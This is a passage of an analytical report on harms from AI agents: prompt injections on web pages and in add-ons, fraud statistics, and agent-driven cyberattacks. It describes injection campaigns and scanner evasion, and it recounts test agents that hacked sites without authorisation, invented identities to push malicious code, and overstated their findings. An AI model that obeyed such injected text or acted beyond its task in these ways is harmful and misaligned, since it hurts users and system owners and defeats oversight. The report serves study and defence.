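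The number of pages also overstates the number of authors, because 54 templates account for 95% of the injected texts, and one template appeared on 1,463 pages across two sites. Injections can last a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This figure overstates how long injections last, because it excludes pages whose injections had disappeared before October 2025.

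Google found a similar mix of pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation and attempts to keep agents away. It saw only a few attempts at data theft, and these were less sophisticated than attacks researchers had already published. The number of malicious texts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

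Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined files that websites publish for AI agents to read. A search of 584,107 files flagged ten as serious prompt injections. Six of these were false alarms, including a blog that explained how language models work. The four real ones, about seven per million files, came from technically skilled people who were joking, testing or making a point. One was meant to make the AI agent behave like a dog. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the site's product.

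### Sites and tools made by criminals

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns that look criminal. In the first, a site posed as documentation for programming software. Its hidden text presented a $3 licence, payable by card or in cryptocurrency, as the way to fix an error. The site offered human visitors the same fake licence. Zscaler also found ten code repositories from the same attacker, all with links to similar sites.

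The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make AI systems recommend the fake site as the real one. In both campaigns, the attackers filled their pages with search terms so that agents looking for the software or for DeBank would find them. Such agents may face a much higher risk than the average of eight pages per million.

Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites, using 26 models. Four of them, all older models from Meta and Google, paid for the fake licence. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site, but only in tests where they could not also see the real one. Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although the agent ran in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit.

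The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none was for the small sum the site requested. Zscaler has no figures for card payments, and it would be impossible to tell from a payment record alone whether an agent or a person had paid. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because small payments are less likely to trigger fraud alerts or exceed an agent's spending limit.

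*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a scam page with hidden text meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published on 28 July, reports that people on criminal forums were selling tools that inject text into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices started at about $150 a month. A buyer who took $3 from each victim would need 50 payments a month to cover that. Proofpoint, which sells email security, doubts that agents would process one of the sample PDFs as intended. It also thinks that most criminals have had little reason to switch to targeting agents while deceiving people still works so well.

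An advertisement shows that someone hopes to sell a tool, but not that the tool works or has buyers. The news stories that followed in August, such as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), are based on Proofpoint's report, so they are not independent evidence.

### Add-ons as a supply chain

Getting an agent to install a malicious add-on makes an attacker's task much easier than hiding text on a web page, because the agent is supposed to follow the add-on's instructions and gives them roughly the same authority as its user's. Software supply chains have long had a similar problem. Programmers build other people's code into their products, and one corrupted component can reach everyone who uses it.

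On 1 February 2026, Levi found nine malicious add-ons from a single attacker on ClawHub, the largest open registry of add-ons for agents. People or their agents had downloaded them about 6,880 times. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of several large registries, notes that users often install add-ons without checking them because they trust the registry. It confirmed 76 malicious payloads, such as programs that steal passwords, among 3,984 add-ons, or about one for every 52. At least eight malicious add-ons were still available when the study came out.

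That rate is thousands of times higher than the rate of injected text on web pages, even though the web figure includes jokes and copyright notices. The study also found a critical security issue in 13.4% of the add-ons (about 534), but most of these have not been shown to be malicious.

Registries and security companies scan add-ons for hostile content. In a test that The Hacker News (2026) reported in June, every scanner that the security firm AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, failed to flag its harmless imitation of a malicious add-on. The add-on claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool. AIR got it accepted into a collection with about 36,000 user endorsements, then promoted it with an Instagram advertisement.

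The add-on itself contained nothing suspicious. It sent the agent to an outside page for setup instructions, and AIR changed that page after the scans. The new instructions made the agent run a small program that sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. Scanners that check an add-on only once, and only the files it contains, can't detect this kind of change. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners. It pointed out that an attacker can keep revising an add-on until a scanner accepts it.

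AIR says that about 26,000 agents sent back an address. If so, the figure is much more informative than a download count, because each of those agents had followed instructions. But the figure comes only from AIR, which was about to launch its own registry of vetted add-ons. Nobody else has confirmed AIR's further claim that it could have taken full control of every agent.

Even a fraction of 26,000 would be a lot for one add-on. A hostile web page that hijacked 0.6% of the agents that read it would need more than four million readings to hijack 26,000. As with Moltbook's instruction file, whoever controls the outside page can also change the instructions for every agent that later fetches it.

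### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents look for instruction files in the folder where they are working. Programmers use these files to explain how a project is organised, and agents are designed to follow them. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a hostile instruction file in a customer's ordinary downloads folder, rather than in a project the customer had downloaded.

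The customer's agent followed the file's instructions and tried to install a known malicious package. Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran. In its headline, the company says that attackers are placing such files from the web, but its evidence of actual attacks is this one file, and its researchers don't know how it arrived. They used their own web page to show that a website could save such a file there without asking the user.

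Forever, which sells protection against such attacks, also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the downloads folder. Elsewhere in the same report, it says that half of the companies it measured had employees using coding agents at all. The second is a broader measure of exposure, since it includes many agents that never open that folder.

A larger campaign did tamper with code that programmers download. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) published 57 malicious packages on 3 June. At the same time, it altered GitHub projects to target the coding agents of people who worked on them.

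### From hostile text to victims

Exposure is the least studied of the three quantities. Common Crawl cites a study by the marketing company Ahrefs in which 97% of the files that sites had published for AI agents received no requests. Khodayari and colleagues found injected text less often on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, so agents that mostly visit well-known sites should encounter less of it than a random sample of sites suggests.

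Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injected texts they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%), with a rate of 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial ones such as GPT. The rate was highest when the researchers removed the page's formatting, which contained clues that the text was hidden. In six trials, the model identified the injection but still followed it. The test measured changes to a summary, so it doesn't show how often an agent with access to money or files would take a harmful action.

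ChatGPT appeared to fetch about 25 million pages a day from the sites of one security company's customers in early 2026. If eight in a million of those pages contained injected text and 0.6% of the injections worked, about one a day would succeed, most likely by spoiling a summary. For injections meant to steal data, the same rough calculation gives about one success every two years. Both estimates would be far too low if attackers could steer agents to their pages, as the two campaigns Zscaler reported tried to do.

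Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a test that security researchers at the company Tenet finished in June 2026. Agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test code on the companies' machines after reading a fake bug report. Tenet also identified 2,388 organisations that were exposed to this kind of attack, but that figure is not a count of hijacked agents.

Agents can also run a stranger's code without reading any hostile text. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a study of 8,265 files that companies had published to guide AI agents. Of these, 120 pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and put harmless code there. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run it, and a few dozen others followed. A filter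 for hostile wording would not have helped, because the instructions were genuine.

News coverage often reports harm when researchers have found only hostile text. AI News (2026) reported that, according to Google, web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents, but Google had found only text written to hijack them. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns Zscaler described, but Zscaler's report documents no losses.

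None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data because an agent obeyed a hostile web page. The closest case is Forever's customer, whose agent obeyed a hostile file but was stopped in time. Some of the 6,880 downloads of malicious add-ons that Levi counted may well have done damage, but a download count doesn't identify anyone who was harmed.

Most of the companies that report such attacks sell protection against them, so they have good reason to publicise any victims they find. But many victims would be hard to find. For example, someone whose agent bought the fake $3 licence would see a small card payment for software and might never question it.

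## Fraud in official figures and reported cases

Official fraud statistics are based on complaints from people who noticed that they had lost money, so a wave of fraud by agents should eventually show up in them. The statistics do show fraud rising, but it is much harder to tell whether agents are contributing to the rise.

### American losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses came to $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The FBI did not record mentions of AI before 2025, so it has no earlier figures to compare these with.

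The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database, which recorded $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses for 2024, 25% more than the year before. The number of reports barely changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. The FTC sorts reports by the fraudster's story, such as an impostor or an online shop, so its totals don't separate out fraud that used AI. Adding them to the FBI's totals would count some complaints twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI.

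Losses reported to the FBI rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before language models could have contributed much. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, and losses have since risen by 21% to 33% a year. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may explain the faster growth before then, so these figures don't show that AI has had no effect, but a 26% rise isn't evidence that it has had one.

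If agents make fraud cheaper, there should be more victims, and many of the new ones should lose small sums. Complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose by 37% in 2025, which fits this prediction. But their total losses rose by 59%, so the average loss grew by about 16%, to $38,500. Among scams that depend on long conversations, complaints from this age group rose by 79% for investment scams but by 34% for romance scams, slightly less than complaints overall. Complaints about government impersonation rose faster than either, by 91%. People probably report small losses less often than large ones, so complaint figures are a poor way to detect an increase in small losses.

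Cheap messages don't always lead to more fraud. According to the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, reports of text-message scams fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, while reports of online scams in which people lost money rose by 31.8%.

### How a complaint comes to mention AI

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when it mentions artificial intelligence. A complaint about a scheme that promised profits from an AI trading program could get the label even if the fraudster used no AI, while a complaint from a victim who unknowingly spent two months writing to a chatbot would not.

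The table shows how often complaints about several types of crime mentioned AI. The FBI's breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints with the AI label.

| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
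| Technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

The romance scam figure almost certainly understates AI use. Some scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day, but their victims would have seen only fluent English. AI use is also hard to detect in business email compromise, where a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment, because a person could have written the same email.

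Victims can recognise a fake celebrity video more easily than AI-written text, because they can find out whether the celebrity endorsed the investment. City of London Police, the lead force for fraud in the UK, describe a victim who invested after seeing such a video on social media and, after losing the money, came across warnings that it was probably AI-generated. Official figures therefore probably over-represent fake videos of famous people and under-represent AI-written text.

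SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That would be right if every labelled complaint involved AI, but the FBI's test doesn't establish this. The FBI compares the $632 million lost to investment scams that mentioned AI with the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is surely true of many victims, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if most of the fraudsters had used no AI.

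### The rise in British reports

Victims identified AI in 193 reports to Report Fraud, the national reporting service for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, in the financial year 2024–25 and in 956 in 2025–26. The losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The City of London Police, announcing the service's annual assessment, put the increase in reports at 395%, which matches the counts they publish. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, quotes the same assessment as recording a 370% increase in reports where AI was "actively identified as an enabler".

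Either percentage sounds alarming mainly because the starting figure was only 193 reports. The increase was 763 reports. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted more than 4 million fraud cases in 2025, according to Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*. That was 11% more than in 2024, or roughly 400,000 extra cases. Losses were almost £1.3 billion. The £9.6 million is equivalent to about 0.7% of that, although the two sources cover different periods and collect their figures differently.

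The number of reports that mention AI can also rise without any change in what fraudsters do. If AI plays a part in 100,000 frauds every year, and 0.2% of victims notice it in the first year and 1% in the second, the count rises from 200 to 1,000. News coverage of deepfakes could plausibly lead more victims to notice AI. Report Fraud also replaced the Action Fraud service partway through the second year, and a new reporting process may prompt different answers.

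Some of the increase is probably real, since the tools for making fake videos and voices have become better and cheaper. But broader measures of British fraud have grown much more slowly. Cifas, a fraud prevention service, recorded 444,000 cases in its national database in 2025, a record but only 6% more than the year before (Sims, *Fraud cases hit record high as criminals adapt and scale” reports Cifas*).

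### Tools and agents

In most of what the FBI and the British police describe as AI-enabled fraud, a person uses AI to write an email, clone a voice or make a video, then decides whom to send it to and what to do next. An agent would also choose the targets, answer replies and ask for the money. Agents could therefore greatly reduce the labour a scam needs, whereas such tools mainly make each worker faster and more convincing.

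The official categories don't separate fraud by AI agents from fraud by people using AI tools. The FBI has one label for AI, and its examples are chat text, cloned voices and fake videos. The FBI comes closest to describing an agent in a passage on investment scams, where it says AI lets fraudsters quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. An agent might be holding those conversations, or workers might be pasting in the text. The British police mention "chatbot technology" in a list that also includes fake websites and manipulated images, but they don't give a number of cases.

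Neither body has published a count of frauds that an agent carried out by itself, so there are no recorded cases and the actual number is unknown.

INTERPOL's 2026 assessment of financial fraud says that agentic AI systems "can autonomously plan and execute complete fraud campaigns". Simulated scams support at least part of this claim, but it concerns what the systems can do, not how many campaigns have been run this way. According to Zawya, the assessment also estimates global fraud losses at $442 billion in 2025 and finds AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. AI may not be the cause of that difference, since large, well-organised gangs may be both more profitable and quicker to adopt AI.

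### Copies of a closed shop

Russell & Bromley, a British chain of upmarket shoe shops, went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought the brand and took down its separate website. Customers kept searching for it, and fraudsters put up copies of the old site to deceive them.

In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was sending people to some of these copies. When its staff asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, it listed products and prices, and some of its source links led to fraudulent sites, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*. ChatGPT also linked to a copy of the website of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain. TechSpot reports that some of the fake sites offered discounts of up to 80%.

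National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* adds that the sites took payment for goods that never arrived and were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. National Trading Standards, a consumer protection body, doesn't say how many visitors paid or how much they lost.

It does say that criminals are "poisoning" models, which would mean planting documents in the data that developers train them on. As evidence, it cites research showing that a fairly small number of documents can plant a hidden weakness even in a large model. This shows that poisoning is possible, but not that anyone did it here. Ask Silver's spokeswoman said only that the model may have been poisoned. ChatGPT linked to sources, which suggests a simpler explanation, that it searched the web and failed to tell the copies from the original. In Russell & Bromley's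 case there was no longer an original to find, but that can't explain the Dunelm copy.

The difference affects the remedy. A poisoned model would need retraining, while fake shops in search results call for better checks on shops, such as how recently a shop registered its web address.

The fraudsters may not have had chatbots in mind, since the same copies would also catch people using an ordinary search engine. But fooling an assistant can help a fraudster. Here, a customer who might have ignored an advertisement for an unfamiliar site received a link to it as the answer to a question. ChatGPT repeated false information without any hidden instructions telling it to. Customers still had to look at the site and decide whether to pay, and some presumably noticed the odd address or the enormous discount. An agent with permission to buy would remove that last check by a person.

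### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six large banks warned that shopping through AI agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of private data. The banks were Bank of America and Capital One (United States), NatWest (Britain), ING (Netherlands), Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB Bank (New Zealand). The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists two risks: agents may ask customers for their card details and type them into websites, and they may steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

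The banks want the following principles to apply:

- Somebody must disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction.
- Agents' decisions should be more transparent, with safeguards for customers' data.
- Consumers and merchants should be free to choose which AI shopping services they use, and different systems should work together.
- Each transaction should carry a record, open to audit, of what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

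The record would be especially useful for investigating fraud. If a customer asked for one pair of shoes and the agent bought three gift cards, the record would show that something went wrong between the request and the payment. It would be less useful when the shop is fake, because the agent did what the customer asked.

The banks were warning about what could happen, at a time when they were losing ground to other companies. *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* (Pizzolato, 2026) had reported in June that Visa was working with OpenAI on payments by agents, that Mastercard was promoting a framework for machine payments, and that the financial apps Robinhood and Coinbase were giving agents access. The consultancy Bain expects banks' profits to come under pressure if companies such as Google and Apple become the usual way to shop through an agent, as happened with Apple Pay.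 NatWest's *Agentic Payments* acknowledges that agents could change "which institutions customers trust when money moves".

Several of the principles would therefore protect the banks' business as well as their customers. Card payments often give customers a way to dispute a purchase, but they also earn fees for the issuing bank. Systems that work together would make it harder for a technology company to shut banks out. The risks may still be real, and banks that have to refund victims have good reason to want less fraud. But the warning is weak evidence of how much fraud agents cause.

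### The search for a hijacked purchasing agent

There is no confirmed public case of someone losing money because a prompt injection hijacked their purchasing agent. In a commentary, RUSI uses an explicitly hypothetical example to ask who would have to bear such a loss. A small business has an agent that pays routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

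One reason for the lack of cases may be that agents have only recently begun to buy much. The FBI's figures end in December 2025 and Report Fraud's in March 2026, months before Meta's agent Muse began to appear in large numbers on shopping sites. Meta said in its third-quarter results that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that purchases averaged over $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). Ten million people in the United States had downloaded the app within 40 days.

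Current fraud totals would not reveal a fairly small number of hijackings. Suppose that Muse makes a million purchases a month at $200 each, and that injected instructions divert one in 10,000 of them to a fraudster. That would mean 100 victims and $20,000 in losses a month, compared with the total of about $1.7 billion a month that people report losing to the FBI's complaint center. Most of the victims would probably complain that their goods never arrived, and the FBI received 56,478 complaints about non-payment and non-delivery in 2025. If the rate were one in 100, there would be 10,000 victims a month, and Meta or the banks handling the disputes would very likely notice.

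Payment companies are in the best position to detect hijacked agents. Stripe, which handles Muse's payments, could compare how often customers dispute purchases made by Muse with how often they dispute purchases they made themselves. A higher dispute rate for Muse would not prove hijacking, because agents also buy the wrong size and fall for ordinary fake shops. Investigators would then need the agent's records to see whether it had read an injected instruction before it paid.

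## Cyberattacks carried out by agents

Cyberattacks by agents are better documented than fraud by agents, because the company that runs the model can often read what the agent did. Criminals or spies ordered some of the recorded attacks. Others happened during tests or routine research, and nobody wanted them.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. One person was able to target many victims this way. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though a few were higher. Anthropic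 does not list any payments, so the report does not show how much the criminal earned.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies and got into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days banning accounts and warning the organisations affected.

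Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each break-in and decided what to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If four hours of Claude's work needs ten minutes of review, one person could supervise about 24 intrusions at once. The real number was probably lower, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work.

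Some outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic's report also left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same intruders. Anthropic did publish traces for several of the cases it reported in 2026. News stories such as the one in The Record repeated Anthropic's findings and so aren't independent confirmation.

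### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows five.

| Attackers | Targets | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Hundreds of gigabytes of data, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
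| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Software companies and their customers, an airline, an energy company | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
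| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which the attacker wanted at least $1.5 million |
| French-speaking hacktivist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions |

These attacks were fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another took roughly three hours to get from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems.

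Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and the hacktivist, who worked alone, is the best example. But for most of these attackers, the report is better evidence that agents speed up people who are already capable than that they enable beginners. The Russian espionage group appears to be one that governments and security companies have followed for years, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, though one of them had been an intern at a security company.

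Several attackers also ran their agents on stolen AI accounts. The hacktivist did so for a month. The account's owner pays for the computing, and the attack appears in the model provider's records under the owner's name.

Government agencies see attacks regardless of which company's models are used. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using agent software built for authorised security testing, and reportedly used one such program to compromise the European Commission in October. Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers access they could use later. The NCSC said the attacks were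 noisy and so easy to detect, but warned that this might not last. The size of the increase is unclear, since "a marked rise" could mean a dozen extra cases or thousands.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which summarises the company's own report, says that a monitoring tool had flagged related activity on 27 June, twelve days before the attack began, but OpenAI let the test run continue. The company now plans to alert staff to such problems within 30 minutes and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves them. Fifteen American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details.

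OpenAI called the breach "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The agents shared discoveries and built on one another's progress, which makes the breach the closest real example of the group abilities that Tomašev and colleagues worry about. A matching test with isolated agents would be needed to show whether the group did something one agent couldn't.

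By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*). A notice may only point out a weakness the organisation might want to fix, and doesn't necessarily mean that agents broke in (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by late September was agents reading public pages to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event the company had seen.

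Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness at another company after a testing error gave the model internet access. In October, Anthropic reported that its agents had tried to break into government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports on a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Agents given a cybersecurity challenge took 19 actions outside the intended scope, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a volunteer who maintains a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused,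 and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

General network monitoring detected the unusual traffic, but AISI had no dedicated system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' safety filters, and some of its instructions contained mistakes.

The disagreement about what the incident means centres on these conditions. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says that describing the agents as "going rogue" hides the decisions people made: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried. He says agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these seem useful, and the developers haven't managed to prevent it despite a financial incentive worth billions of dollars. Ciaran Martin,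 the NCSC's founding chief executive, thinks people have lumped together incidents that had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring.

### Research tasks that turned into attacks

Mitchell's explanation fits less well with the cases that Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published in September, because the agents apparently had ordinary research tasks. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that could not get some public data by normal means and then tried to hack the sites that held it. In May and June, they targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health institute. The researchers link the last two attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. The same group also filled a German wiki with messages.

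Each attempt was small, and none appears to have succeeded. But Cable and colleagues worked from incomplete public records. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, so the records may leave out part of what happened.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including one rudimentary hacking attempt that failed. The agents were trying to find which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment, a question that seems to come from a public benchmark. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

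At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 recorded requests contained attacks, apparently from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The researchers don't confidently attribute these attacks to OpenAI. They found no case in either country of an agent reaching non-public information.

The behaviour is probably not limited to models from the largest American developers. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October post by volunteers about agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models. The agents tried to get around restrictions on a website during benchmark runs, but the volunteers could not establish that any succeeded.

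### Simple attacks in bulk

Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor and a lead author on the Transluce reports, told Axios that the attacks were "quite limited, quite rudimentary". Models mostly exploit kinds of weakness that defenders have known about for decades and know how to prevent. Michael Morgenstern, a partner at DayBlink Consulting, agreed that none of the attacks were new, "but now a single person with AI can run them at scale".

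If one organisation in 1,000 has left an old weakness open, a person who checks 20 organisations a week will find one about once a year. An equally skilled agent that checks 20,000 a week will find 20 every week. Agents therefore expose weaknesses that used to be fairly safe because nobody had looked for them.

If this is the main danger, familiar precautions should still work. The agent in the example would find half as many victims if half of the exposed organisations closed the security gap. The NCSC says best practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. But Cable calls it "quite concerning" that agents attempted these attacks without being given a hacking task, and old weaknesses don't explain why they did.

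### A simulated company network

The attacks may become more complex. AISI tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

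AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With only 12 runs, its true success rate could be as low as 78%, which would still be a large increase from GPT-5.6 Sol's zero.

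By the break-even formula for fraud, $168 per run is very little, since a single payment of $75,000, the lowest demand in the 2025 extortion campaign, would cover about 446 runs. A real attack would cost more, because in the test nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

The absence of defenders on Zero Energy may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model succeeded in 100% of its tests of finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra improved much more at breaking in than at hiding, so an alert security team might have stopped some of the runs that succeeded on Zero Energy.

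Safeguards would also stop some attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in a test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, though OpenAI might notice the failed attempts and close the account. Attackers, like fraudsters, can also switch to open models, and the NCSC already lists these models among the reasons for the rise in attacks.

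### The same models in defenders' hands

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin, 2026). Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign, and argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells Claude to both software companies and security teams, but the number of patches suggests that the argument is at least partly right.

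A patch protects only the organisations that install it, and many can't do so immediately because they have to test it and take systems offline. An attacker loses little if their agent makes a mistake on somebody else's network, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive agent wrongly shuts down a server. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He thinks autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

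The figures on attacks are inconclusive. On 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both observations could be correct if attackers were using agents for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, since the total number of attacks would not increase. The NCSC may also have needed time to recognise the pattern.

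### Incidents without a total

None of these reports gives the rate at which agents carry out attacks, because nobody outside the companies knows how many runs passed without incident. According to Sabin, companies and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models went beyond the limits of their tests. If there were 30,000 such cases, the rate would be 0.3% in 10 million runs but 0.0003% in 10 billion.

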